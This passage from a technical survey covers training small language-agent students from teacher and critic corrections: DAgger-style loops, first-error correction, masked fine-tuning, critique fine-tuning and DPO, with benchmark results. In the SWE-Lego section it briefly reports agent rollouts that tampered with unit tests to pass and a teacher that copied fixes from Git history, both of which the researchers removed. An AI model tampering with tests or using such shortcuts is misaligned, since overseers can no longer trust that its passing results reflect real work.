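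However, the first bound measures $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's states and the second measures it on the student's. The student may find it harder to match the teacher on its own states, because its mistakes can lead to messier situations. With an error rate of 3% on those states and $u = 5$, the second bound would be 7.5.

Later theory also shows that behaviour cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the log loss, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and the student uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. Without further assumptions about the student, querying the teacher during training cannot improve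 on this. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between student and teacher, with reward scaled for length, did not widen as the tasks got longer.

The assumption that the student can represent the teacher is a strong one for language agents. A small student may not be able to reproduce a much larger teacher, and a teacher with privileged information acts on facts the student never sees. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that when the student cannot represent the teacher, any next-token-prediction-style objective amplifies errors by a factor that grows at least linearly with sequence length.

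The comparison also depends on how one counts the data. Foster and colleagues count whole rollouts. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead, and shows that querying the teacher on the student's states needs fewer labels than cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from. Counting states is more relevant when the trainer pays for each label.

### The DAgger loop

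Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train the student on the states it actually reaches. The student acts, the teacher supplies the actions it would have taken, and the next student trains on all the data collected so far. LEAP follows the same loop but collects only failed rollouts, while DAgger in its simplest form asks the teacher about every state the student reaches.

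The student's own actions decide what happens next, and the teacher's answers serve only as labels. If the student opens `format.py` at turn 3, the label for that turn is "open `timezone.py`". At turn 4 `format.py` is still open, and the label is whatever the teacher would do from there, such as tracing the date back to where it was computed. The data cover both the mistake and how to recover from it. Keeping the earlier data matters because the next student may return to situations that only a previous student encountered.

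The first few students make many mistakes and reach states that a better student never will. Ross and colleagues therefore let the teacher control a fraction $\beta$ of the steps during collection, as long as the average of $\beta$ over all rounds shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, which included a racing game and Super Mario Bros., letting the teacher control the steps only in the first round often worked best.

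DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows how this can go wrong with a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to copy. A student that drives off the cliff at once could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

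Their alternative, AggreVaTe, takes the cost of each mistake into account. The student acts until a random moment and tries an action, and the expert then completes the task. The algorithm records the total cost from that moment on and trains the student to choose actions that keep this cost low. This can mislead the student when the expert can do things the student cannot. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. If the expert drives the short road without trouble, that road has the lower cost, and the student learns to take it even if it cannot stay on it. A critic's correction can likewise start a plan that only the critic could finish.

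### Letting the teacher act during the rollout

The original loop has two practical drawbacks for language agents. A weak student may go wrong early, leaving the teacher to label dozens of turns in a hopeless attempt. And since the environment never carries out the teacher's answers, there is no final result to test them against. Newer methods therefore let the teacher take some of the actions:

| Method | Who acts | What the student trains on |
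|---|---|---|
| DAgger in its simplest form | The student, after the first round | The teacher's answer in every state |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | At each turn, the teacher with probability $\beta$, otherwise the student | The teacher's answer in every state |
| Partway handover | The student until a chosen turn, then the teacher | The teacher's turns, or its answers in every state |
| First-error correction | The student, except where the teacher replaces a wrong step | The corrected step, or the whole corrected rollout |

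Lauffer and colleagues use partway handover and call the results on-policy expert corrections. They draw the handover turn at random between 0 and 30. At that turn, they convert the history into the teacher's format and let the teacher continue, with no indication that another model wrote the first part. In one rollout, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns. The teacher then found the bug and wrote, tested and submitted a patch.

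Lauffer and colleagues keep only rollouts whose final patch passes all the unit tests. They then remove repetitive rollouts, in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or issued 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. Finally, they mask the student's turns, so the new student sees those turns as context but is not trained to reproduce them.

The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Compared with cloning full teacher rollouts, on-policy expert corrections gave relative improvements of 14% for the 7B student and 13% for the 32B student. After training on 961 corrected rollouts and 961 full teacher rollouts, the 32B student solved 39.0% of the issues, 23 more issues than after training on 2,000 full teacher rollouts alone. Mixing corrected and full teacher rollouts worked better than using either alone. The best model solved 40.0%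 after training on 961 corrected and 2,000 full rollouts, compared with 36.0% after training on 3,000 full rollouts.

Masking and filtering turned out to matter a great deal:

| Student and test set | Before | Full method | Student's turns not masked | Repetitive rollouts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SWE-bench Lite | 13.3% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 31.2% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 36.4% |

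Training the 32B student on its own turns as well as the teacher's removed almost all of the gain. For the 7B student, the repetition filter removed only about 8% of the rollouts, but leaving them in made the student worse than before training. All of those rollouts had passed the unit tests. Some tasks are easy enough that an agent can read the same file over and over and still happen to find the fix, and fine-tuning on those rollouts then teaches it to repeat itself.

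Lauffer and colleagues also fine-tuned the students entirely on their own successful rollouts. This hardly helped the 7B student and severely reduced the 32B student's score, even with the unit tests and the repetition filter in place. Loops therefore cannot fully explain the result, and passing the tests is evidently a poor guide to whether each step was worth copying.

If covariate shift is the problem, later handovers should help more, because the teacher takes over in states less like those it would reach itself. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrected rollouts by handover turn and trained a 32B student separately on an equal number from each group. The student scored 31.0% with handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% at turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% at turns 16 to 30. The trend is in the expected direction, but the gap between the first and last groups is only eight issues out of 500.

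### Mixing turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared turn-by-turn mixing with a version of partway handover that they call AggreVaTe-style. This version takes only its collection method from AggreVaTe, and the student trains to reproduce the teacher's actions instead of learning from costs. In both methods the teacher supplies an action in every state, including those where the student acts.

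The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30B Qwen3 model specialised in coding. In each of five rounds, Li and colleagues collected rollouts on 512 tasks and kept those that ended with a valid patch, whether or not it passed the tests. They evaluated the students on the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that they could run:

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
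|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful rollouts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style handover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation also uses the student's rollouts, but trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities. DAgger-style mixing beat it by 3.9 points (about 18 issues) for the 4B student and by 3.6 points for the 8B student.

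GRPO trained on only 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, while the other methods drew on 2,338. Its low scores do not show how reinforcement learning would compare if trained on the same tasks.

SFT also had a disadvantage, because its training set contained only the 684 teacher rollouts that passed the tests. To check whether this explained the difference, Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples on 100 of the SWE-bench issues. With the most data, the 4B student solved 26% after DAgger-style training and 19% after SFT. Both methods also made the student more likely to submit a patch. It did so for 52.1% of issues before training, 97.6% after SFT and 97.9% after DAgger-style training. Because the two trained students submitted patches at nearly the same rate, DAgger's advantage must come mainly from better patches.

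Li and colleagues also measured drift directly, as the reverse KL divergence from the teacher on states the 4B student reached by itself. During SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger-style training, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The rise during SFT is consistent with covariate shift, since the student's fit to the teacher's states was still improving.

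After about 3,000 samples, the divergence for on-policy distillation was still near 0.126, and the student solved 13% of the 100 issues, compared with 20% for DAgger-style training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the early rollouts, in which a weak student often reached a dead end and the teacher had to grade what followed.

In DAgger-style training, the teacher's share of the turns started at 100%, fell by 20 percentage points per round and stopped at 60%. At that level, the student had about a 1% chance of controlling any given five turns in a row, so it rarely saw the results of a long series of its own decisions. The handover method gave it much longer stretches of control but produced lower scores. Students this weak may learn more from making a few mistakes before the teacher quickly takes over than from a long failure, though Li and colleagues did not test a lower final share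 for the teacher.

### Correcting the first decisive error

With random mixing and handovers, the teacher spends much of its effort on turns where the student was doing fine. A critic that reads the whole rollout can instead look for the turn where things went wrong.

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, studied how much one such turn matters. They used ALFWorld because it comes with a program that finds the shortest solution from any state. They call an action a pivotal mistake if it makes the shortest remaining solution longer or the task impossible. Across three Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, 59% of failed rollouts contained at least one pivotal mistake. The first came at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30, and the agents then continued for an average of 18 to 21 more turns without recovering.

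He and colleagues replayed 72 of the 8B model's failures from the first pivotal mistake, changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the rollout | Success after replay |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 7% |
| Correct action at a later turn | 17% |
| Correct action at the pivotal turn | 59% |
| Mistake left in, correct actions at the next two turns | 58% |

Giving the model another try did not help, so the gain came from the correction. The last row is relevant to the recoverability term $u$ in DAgger's bound. Two guided turns after the mistake worked about as well as preventing it, so a competent teacher could easily repair most of these mistakes, but the student almost never repaired them on its own.

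*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCoRe, a method that builds training data by correcting the student's earliest error. The student first learns the basic format from a small set of teacher rollouts, then attempts new tasks alone. If its answer is wrong, the teacher replaces the first bad step and the student continues from there. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. A rollout enters the fine-tuning data only if the student eventually gets the right answer. This indirectly checks the corrections, which LEAP does not do. It also screens out plans that only the teacher could carry out, because the student has to finish the task itself.

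The student was a 7B Qwen2.5 model and the teacher a 72B model from the same family. Across eight benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, a student that cloned full teacher rollouts averaged 43.0, while one that cloned the teacher on a fifth of the tasks and then trained on corrected rollouts averaged 46.1. Both scores come from fine-tuning alone, before the reinforcement learning stage that Lyu and colleagues add.

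The student generates most of the text in a SCoRe rollout, and the new student trains on the full corrected solution. Lauffer and colleagues found that this kind of training harmed their 32B model. Task length may explain the difference, since SCoRe's agents took at most eight steps in reinforcement learning and evaluation, while the software agents could take dozens.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that with first-error correction, the extra cost grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of steps. In the example with 50 steps and a 1% error rate, their bound falls from 12.25 to 0.5. But the proof assumes that the student already has a 1% error rate on the states it reaches itself, which is what training has to achieve. They describe the result as conditional, not as a guarantee that the shift disappears.

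The approach depends on finding the right turn. Most environments have no program that can compute the shortest solution, so in training He and colleagues used a larger language model to pick out suspicious turns and suggest better actions. In 77.8% of failed ALFWorld rollouts, at least one of the turns it picked was within one turn of the true pivotal mistake. When they placed the same kind of hints at random turns, a 1.7B student's success rate fell from 73.7% to 62.6%.

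Because the learner will still make mistakes, He and colleagues also have the teacher provide good actions for the one or two turns after each mistake. On WebShop, adding these recovery turns raised the best validation score by 21.5 points over correcting the mistake alone. On ALFWorld's test games, the gain was much smaller, from 72.5% to 73.7%.

*SteerDistill* (2026) adds a test for each correction. It compares a failed student rollout with a successful teacher rollout and finds the first turn where they diverge. The teacher writes a prompt to guide the student at that turn, and the student tries again from the restored state. If the result fails a check, the teacher revises the prompt, up to a fixed number of attempts. Once the result passes, the student continues without guidance.

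### How many teacher steps to pay for

All these methods use a large model to teach a small one, and their cost depends on how often the large model has to process and generate text. SCoRe's corrections are short, and most tasks that needed help needed only one. For those tasks, the correction used an average of 811 tokens in mathematics and 1,260 in search, including the prompt. Li and colleagues, by contrast, query the large model at every turn of every rollout.

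*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares ways of spending a teacher budget once a student has learned the basics by cloning. The trainer can buy more full demonstrations, or let the teacher continue the student's rollouts from random turns, either for a few steps or to the end. The study counts everything the teacher generates, including continuations that a filter later discards. The tests were ALFWorld, HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia searches) and TB-Dev (a set of 70 command-line tasks). For each, the study reports the shortest continuation that clearly improved on the initial student and at least matched the best student trained on full demonstrations alone:

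| Test | Steps per continuation | Gain over the best cloned student, in points (95% interval) | Teacher cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
| TB-Dev | 3 | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

The saving on TB-Dev is large, but the interval for the gain is wide. On ALFWorld, stopping after five steps used 22% fewer teacher tokens than continuing to the end, and the score fell by 1.77 points, which was within the margin of error.

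A few teacher steps cost only a little more than one, because the teacher has to process the whole history of an unfamiliar rollout before it can write anything. It can reuse most of that work on the next turn, and providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price for the reused part. On TB-Dev, going from one step to three raised the teacher's cost by 11% and the score by 7.76 points. In very long continuations, however, the later states are mostly the teacher's own work, and the student is less likely to reach them.

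Querying the teacher only when the student has failed also reduced the teacher's cost, by 30.4% on HotpotQA and 41.5% on ALFWorld, compared with continuing every rollout to the end. Accuracy fell by 0.48 points on HotpotQA, and on ALFWorld the difference was within the margin of error. On HotpotQA, training on only the first three steps of each continuation recovered 0.34 points, possibly because the last steps are poor examples when the teacher needs many steps to succeed. Discarding the teacher's unsuccessful continuations had no clear effect on accuracy and did not reduce the teacher's cost, since it had already written them.

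The study also compared short continuations with other uses of computing time. On HotpotQA, a student trained on one-step continuations reached 50.4% accuracy in the equivalent of about 0.37 hours on an eight-GPU machine, counting the teacher's fees as machine time at $20 an hour. GRPO, starting from the same cloned student, needed 1.67 hours to pass that level. On ALFWorld, three-step continuations took 0.67 GPU-hours and reached 77.2% on unfamiliar games, while on-policy distillation peaked at 72.9% in a 9.9 GPU-hour run.

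The right amount of help also changes as the student improves. *DTDD* (2026) lets the teacher take over only when its behaviour differs from the student's by more than a set threshold. On ALFWorld, the teacher took over 90.2% of the time at the start of training and almost never after the student had improved. Around update 180 the two briefly diverged again, and the takeovers resumed without anyone changing the schedule. DTDD's best average success rate was 81.3%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

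## Supervised fine-tuning on corrected demonstrations

Once a critic has corrected the student's actions, the simplest way to use the corrections is to fine-tune the student on them. The trainer still has to decide which tokens count towards the loss, which examples to keep from one round to the next, and how much of the critic's text to use as the target.

### From a corrected turn to a training example

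Take the turn where the student opened `format.py`. The training example begins with everything the student had seen by then: the bug report, its own earlier turns and the output of its commands. The trainer removes the faulty action and puts the critic's in its place. The result is one long string of tokens, and the student should learn to write only the last few. A mask selects them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the masked loss as

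$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the student should learn to produce and 0 for tokens it should only read. For the invoice bug, the mask could look like this:

| Part of the example | Written by | $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | User | 0 |
| Command to run the tests | Student | 0 |
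| Test output: the wrong invoices were all issued near midnight | Environment | 0 |
| "Only invoices near midnight are wrong, so I will check the time zones." | Critic | 1 |
| Open `timezone.py` | Critic | 1 |

Unless the environment's output is masked out of the loss, the model learns to invent what a tool would have returned instead of calling it, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The loss still falls smoothly, so the training curve does not show the problem. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), which trains advertising agents, also divides the loss by the number of unmasked tokens so that long rollouts full of tool calls do not dominate the update.

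The student's earlier turns can count towards the loss if they are known to be good. Otherwise, masking them is safer, since Lauffer and colleagues lost almost all of their 32B student's gain when they left them unmasked.

An example can also keep the faulty action and its result in the context, with a mask of 0, and use the critic's next step as the target, which teaches the student to recover from mistakes. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) compares these options for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. Error-free expert rollouts were not enough to teach the agents to cope with their environment. Rollouts with failed attempts and recoveries worked better when the trainer masked the failed turns, because the agents then repeated invalid actions less often.

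### Bad steps in good rollouts

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used error messages to find faulty steps in a teacher's rollouts on software issues. It masked each turn whose command produced an error, unless the error came from running tests or reproducing the bug, which are a normal part of debugging. Masking raised an 8B student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.2% to 42.2% and a 32B student's from 50.4% to 52.6%.

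Error messages often come too late to identify the decisive mistake. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines 1,184 failed rollouts by command-line coding agents. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. Opening `format.py` produces no error message, so this kind of mask would miss it. A critic that can find the first wrong step is therefore useful for masking as well as correcting.

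Filters on whole rollouts have a similar weakness. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that SFT trains the student on every response in a rollout, including loops and invented reasoning, even if the final patch passes the tests. Tao and colleagues removed about 500 low-quality rollouts that had passed the tests, including some that had tampered with them, and the 8B student's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, or three more issues out of 500. They then added 4,000 rollouts that had found the right file but failed to fix the bug, and the score rose to 42.2%. They also noticed the teacher looking up fixes in the projects' Git history. Fine-tuning would have taught the student to do the same, so they hid the history before collecting the data.

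### Pooling the rounds

DAgger-style training keeps corrections from earlier rounds, and these stay useful because the right action in a state does not depend on which student reached it. An advantage in reinforcement learning becomes outdated sooner because it compares an action with what the student could achieve at the time. However, pooling the rounds dilutes the newest data. If five rounds each add the same number of examples, only a fifth of the final dataset comes from the latest student's mistakes.

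The trainer can continue from the latest student or start again from an earlier model. *Motif 3* (2026) took the second approach with a model of about 314 billion parameters. It first fine-tuned a preliminary model and used it to identify decisions that tended to go wrong in failed rollouts. It then generated related tasks and collected corrected actions or continuations for them. Finally, it mixed these with complete rollouts and the rest of the fine-tuning data, and trained the final student from the pretrained checkpoint rather than from the preliminary model.

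Tao and colleagues instead kept training the same student through three stages, from easy tasks to hard ones, and repeated all the earlier data in each new stage to limit forgetting. Ordering the data this way added 0.4 points for the 8B student and 0.8 for the 32B student.

### What the loss leaves out

In the masked example above, `format.py` does not appear. The student's mistake led the critic to correct that turn, but the example would be identical if the student had opened `invoice.py` instead. The gradient shows what this means for training. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$ and $a^*$ is the corrected action, then

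$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a} = \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \mathbf{1}[a = a^*],$$

where the last term is 1 for the corrected action and 0 for every other. Training lowers the logits of all the other actions in proportion to their current probability, whether they are good or bad. With the probabilities used earlier and steps of size 1, the student changes as follows:

| Action | Before | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
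|---|---|---|---|
| Open `format.py` (the mistake) | 70.0% | 60.8% | 24.2% |
| Open `invoice.py` (also wrong) | 29.9% | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| Open `timezone.py` (the target) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 52.6% |

The first step makes another wrong file more likely, because most of the probability that `format.py` loses goes to the next most likely action. With more steps, the target becomes the most likely action and both wrong files become less likely. A good alternative, such as running a failing test again with more detailed output, would become less likely too.

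Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, tested whether it helps to show the student a likely mistake as well. For each state in a set of expert rollouts, they sampled an action from the untrained student and discarded it if it matched the expert's. They then showed the student both actions in random order. In one version, the student reasoned about the two and earned a reward through GRPO for picking the expert's. In another, it learned the right choice by SFT. Both versions then went through the same imitation and reinforcement learning stages. The results for an 8B Qwen3 student were:

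| First stage | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Choice learned by SFT | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| Choice learned by GRPO, no instruction to reason | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
| Choice learned by GRPO, with reasoning | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

SFT on the choice made little difference overall, even though the example now included the mistake. GRPO without reasoning did no better. The student improved most clearly when it had to work out its own reasons and was rewarded for reaching the right conclusion. The method assumes the expert's action is better than the student's, so it would penalise an equally good alternative.

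### Choosing the target text

The shortest training target is the corrected action alone. Adding the reasoning behind it could help the student choose the right action in unseen states, but it also gives the student more text to copy and the critic more chances to make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) varies the correctness of the reasoning and the final answer separately, because SFT trains the student on both. In LEAP, when the teacher used the hidden state too freely, its reasons harmed the student even though its actions were right.

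Liu and colleagues compare different training targets using the same expert rollouts. Early Experience trains the student to explain why the expert's action is better and then give the action. SAND trains it to discuss several possible actions before giving one. Agent-R trains it on rollouts that start with a mistake and then correct it. One of the two students was Olmo 3, a 7B model.

| Target | Qwen3, ALFWorld | Qwen3, WebShop | Qwen3, ScienceWorld | Olmo 3, ALFWorld |
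|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 | 62.6 |
| Explanation and action (Early Experience) | 86.4 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| Discussion and action (SAND) | 85.7 | 20.3 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Mistake and revision (Agent-R) | 87.9 | 24.1 | 17.0 | 66.4 |

None of the longer targets was reliably better than the action alone. Written explanations helped Qwen3 slightly but lowered Olmo 3's ALFWorld score by 20 points, so it is worth testing the target format on the student being trained before collecting many corrections.

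For single answers, the critic can rewrite the whole answer, as in Constitutional AI. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* instead keeps a wrong first answer in the context, masked from the loss, and trains the student on the critique and revision that follow, which teaches it to repair its own work. If the first answer was right, the target ends after the critique, so the student also learns when to stop. *Double-Checker* (2025) uses a similar format. Rewriting a whole agent rollout is harder, because one changed action can change everything the environment returns afterwards.

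### Critique Fine-Tuning

The target can also be a critique, with no revised answer required. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) gave a student model a question $x$ and an existing answer $y$, and trained it to write GPT-4o's critique $c$ by maximising $\log P_\theta(c \mid x, y)$. The student learns from mistakes in $y$ because it has to identify whether the answer is wrong and explain why. At test time, it answers new questions without writing a critique.

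They used 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with answers collected from educational websites. More than half of those answers were wrong. For comparison, they ran SFT on the raw answers, on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and on answers GPT-4o wrote itself. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with the better of the last two in the "Best SFT" column:

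| Student | Before training | SFT on raw answers | Best SFT | Critique Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques scored 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points higher than training on the best SFT targets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when trained on shorter critiques, so the gain is not explained by critiques being longer than most answers. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it scored 52.0, which was also above the best SFT result.

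Training on critiques of the student model's own answers gave 55.1, slightly less than the 57.1 from critiques of the collected answers. Using the student's own mistakes therefore did not help here, unlike in the agent experiments. One possible reason is that the student gives only a single answer, so a mistake cannot lead it to unfamiliar states in later steps. The evidence also comes from mathematics, where a critique can contain most of a correct solution. Two of the six benchmarks are small, including AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

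### Strong critics and weak teachers

If SFT on a strong model's text can achieve this much, some gains credited to reinforcement learning may come from the model that supplied the feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility for the chat models of the time. Developers commonly fine-tuned a student on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 to judge its outputs. The second stage introduced both a stronger model and a different training method, so either could have caused an improvement.

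Sharma and colleagues separated the two by training several base models on the same prompts in different ways:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest with GPT-4 as the critic.
3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.
4. The same as the second, but with GPT-4 as the teacher too.

They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each student's answers to those of an older GPT-3 model on 805 instructions. The second recipe usually beat the first, often by more than 10 points. But the third matched or beat the second for every base model, and the fourth gave little or no improvement over the third. Results were similar with Claude as teacher and critic. The test should have favoured feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, provided the training preferences and judged the final answers.

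Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem of 100 actions, where the teacher's choices rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own samples can only favour the best of these weaker choices, so imitating the teacher works better. They add that feedback could still work better if the student sometimes produces something better than the teacher does. They also warn against extending the result to human feedback, since people may find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. For reinforcement learning they used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so they did not test methods that keep sampling from the student as it improves.

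Later results differ on whether reinforcement learning improves on SFT. Wang and colleagues' best student averaged 50.2 on five mathematics benchmarks, close to the 50.9 of SimpleRL, a student trained with reinforcement learning. Its training took 8 GPU-hours, not counting GPT-4o's work, while SimpleRL's took 1,152. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, GRPO after imitation raised Qwen3's WebShop success from 28.0% to 39.5%, while a second round of imitation on the same expert rollouts raised it to 31.4%. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce gains that more SFT does not, but a fair comparison would use SFT on data from the best teacher available.

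### A case where correction data barely helped

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 12B to retract or correct its own false statements. Small classifiers called probes read the model's internal activations and flag claims that are probably false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are used as rewards.

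Early in the project, the researchers tried SFT on the correction probe's training data. After 1,000 to 3,000 steps, the rate of fixed errors had improved by only about 2 to 4%, a gain that reinforcement learning achieved comparatively easily. In the final reinforcement learning runs, the rate rose from about 4% to 10% by step 96 and 16.5% by step 360.

Prasad and colleagues abandoned SFT because of this result and because expanding the dataset to the scale of their reinforcement learning batches would have cost too much. They later noted that the experiment had included neither retractions nor a full evaluation, and ran a second one with both. This time SFT reduced false statements by 39.4% when Gemma's retractions and corrections were inserted into its answers as it wrote. That was 8 points better than untrained Gemma with the same probes, but more than 15 points short of reinforcement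 learning. The SFT student retracted about three times as many errors as it fixed, and still made as many false statements in the first place.

These reasons for stopping and trying again don't explain why SFT did so poorly. One likely cause is that Gemma wrote the target corrections itself, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only graded them. Only 14.7% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error, whereas 69.4% of its retractions succeeded. The length of the second run matches two passes over the successful attempts alone, about 177,000 examples. Training on those would have taught Gemma to repeat its occasional successes, without adding the knowledge that a better-informed critic could have supplied.

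The form of the corrections may also have been easier to learn than their content. Phrases that introduce a correction recur in thousands of examples, whereas each missing fact may appear only once. A retraction needs no new fact, which would explain why the student learned to retract errors more readily than to fix them.

The amount of data differed too. Reinforcement learning used 32,768 attempts per step, or about 11.8 million over 360 steps, and the failed attempts also contributed to the updates. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against SFT on corrections from a strong critic, but it shows that filtering a student's own attempts can be a poor substitute for such corrections.

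### When supervised fine-tuning is the right update

SFT suits cases where the critic is reliable, as shown by the damage raw answers caused in Wang and colleagues' work. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* likewise recommends SFT when the teacher reliably covers the desired behaviour, but notes that SFT cannot directly reward successful behaviour missing from the demonstrations.

The student must also be able to reproduce the target from the information it will have in use. A quick check is to fine-tune on some of the corrections and see whether the student's actions improve on held-out tasks. If the loss falls but the actions do not improve, the student may be learning the critic's wording or memorising individual answers.

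SFT is most attractive when there are few examples, because a single correction provides a target even on a task where every GRPO attempt fails. The benefit of more examples can level off quickly. Sharma and colleagues found that Llama 7B gained almost as much from SFT on 10% of their prompts as on all of them. A trainer can therefore start with a small batch of corrections and test the student again before collecting more.

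## Preference optimisation on original and corrected actions

Preference optimisation trains on both the student's original action and the critic's correction, whereas supervised fine-tuning on corrections uses only the latter. Each update makes the correction more likely relative to the original action. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which began as a simpler way to learn from human comparisons.

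### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The student should earn a high reward $r(s,a)$ without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the student as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

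The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this expression is the reference policy with each action reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

The term $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible output, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

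$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the probability that action $a^+$ beats action $a^-$ at $\sigma(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both actions belong to the same state, so $Z(s)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then fit the student so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible, which gives the DPO loss:

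$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(s,a^+) - \hat r(s,a^-)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ measures how much more likely the student has made an action than the reference policy did. Training needs no separate reward model and no new samples. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(s,a^-) - \hat r(s,a^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

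Each update therefore combines an SFT step towards the preferred action with an SFT step away from the rejected one. The weight on both steps starts at one half and shrinks as the student learns to favour the preferred action. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, removing this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. Both rewards are zero before training, so the loss starts at $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred output by 1 and that of the rejected output by 7. The gap is then $0.1 \times (-1 + 7) = 0.6$, and the loss drops to $-\log\sigma(0.6) = 0.437$, even though the preferred output is only 37% as likely as it was before training. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred output had risen by 3 and that of the rejected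 output had fallen by 3.

### A correction is already a pair

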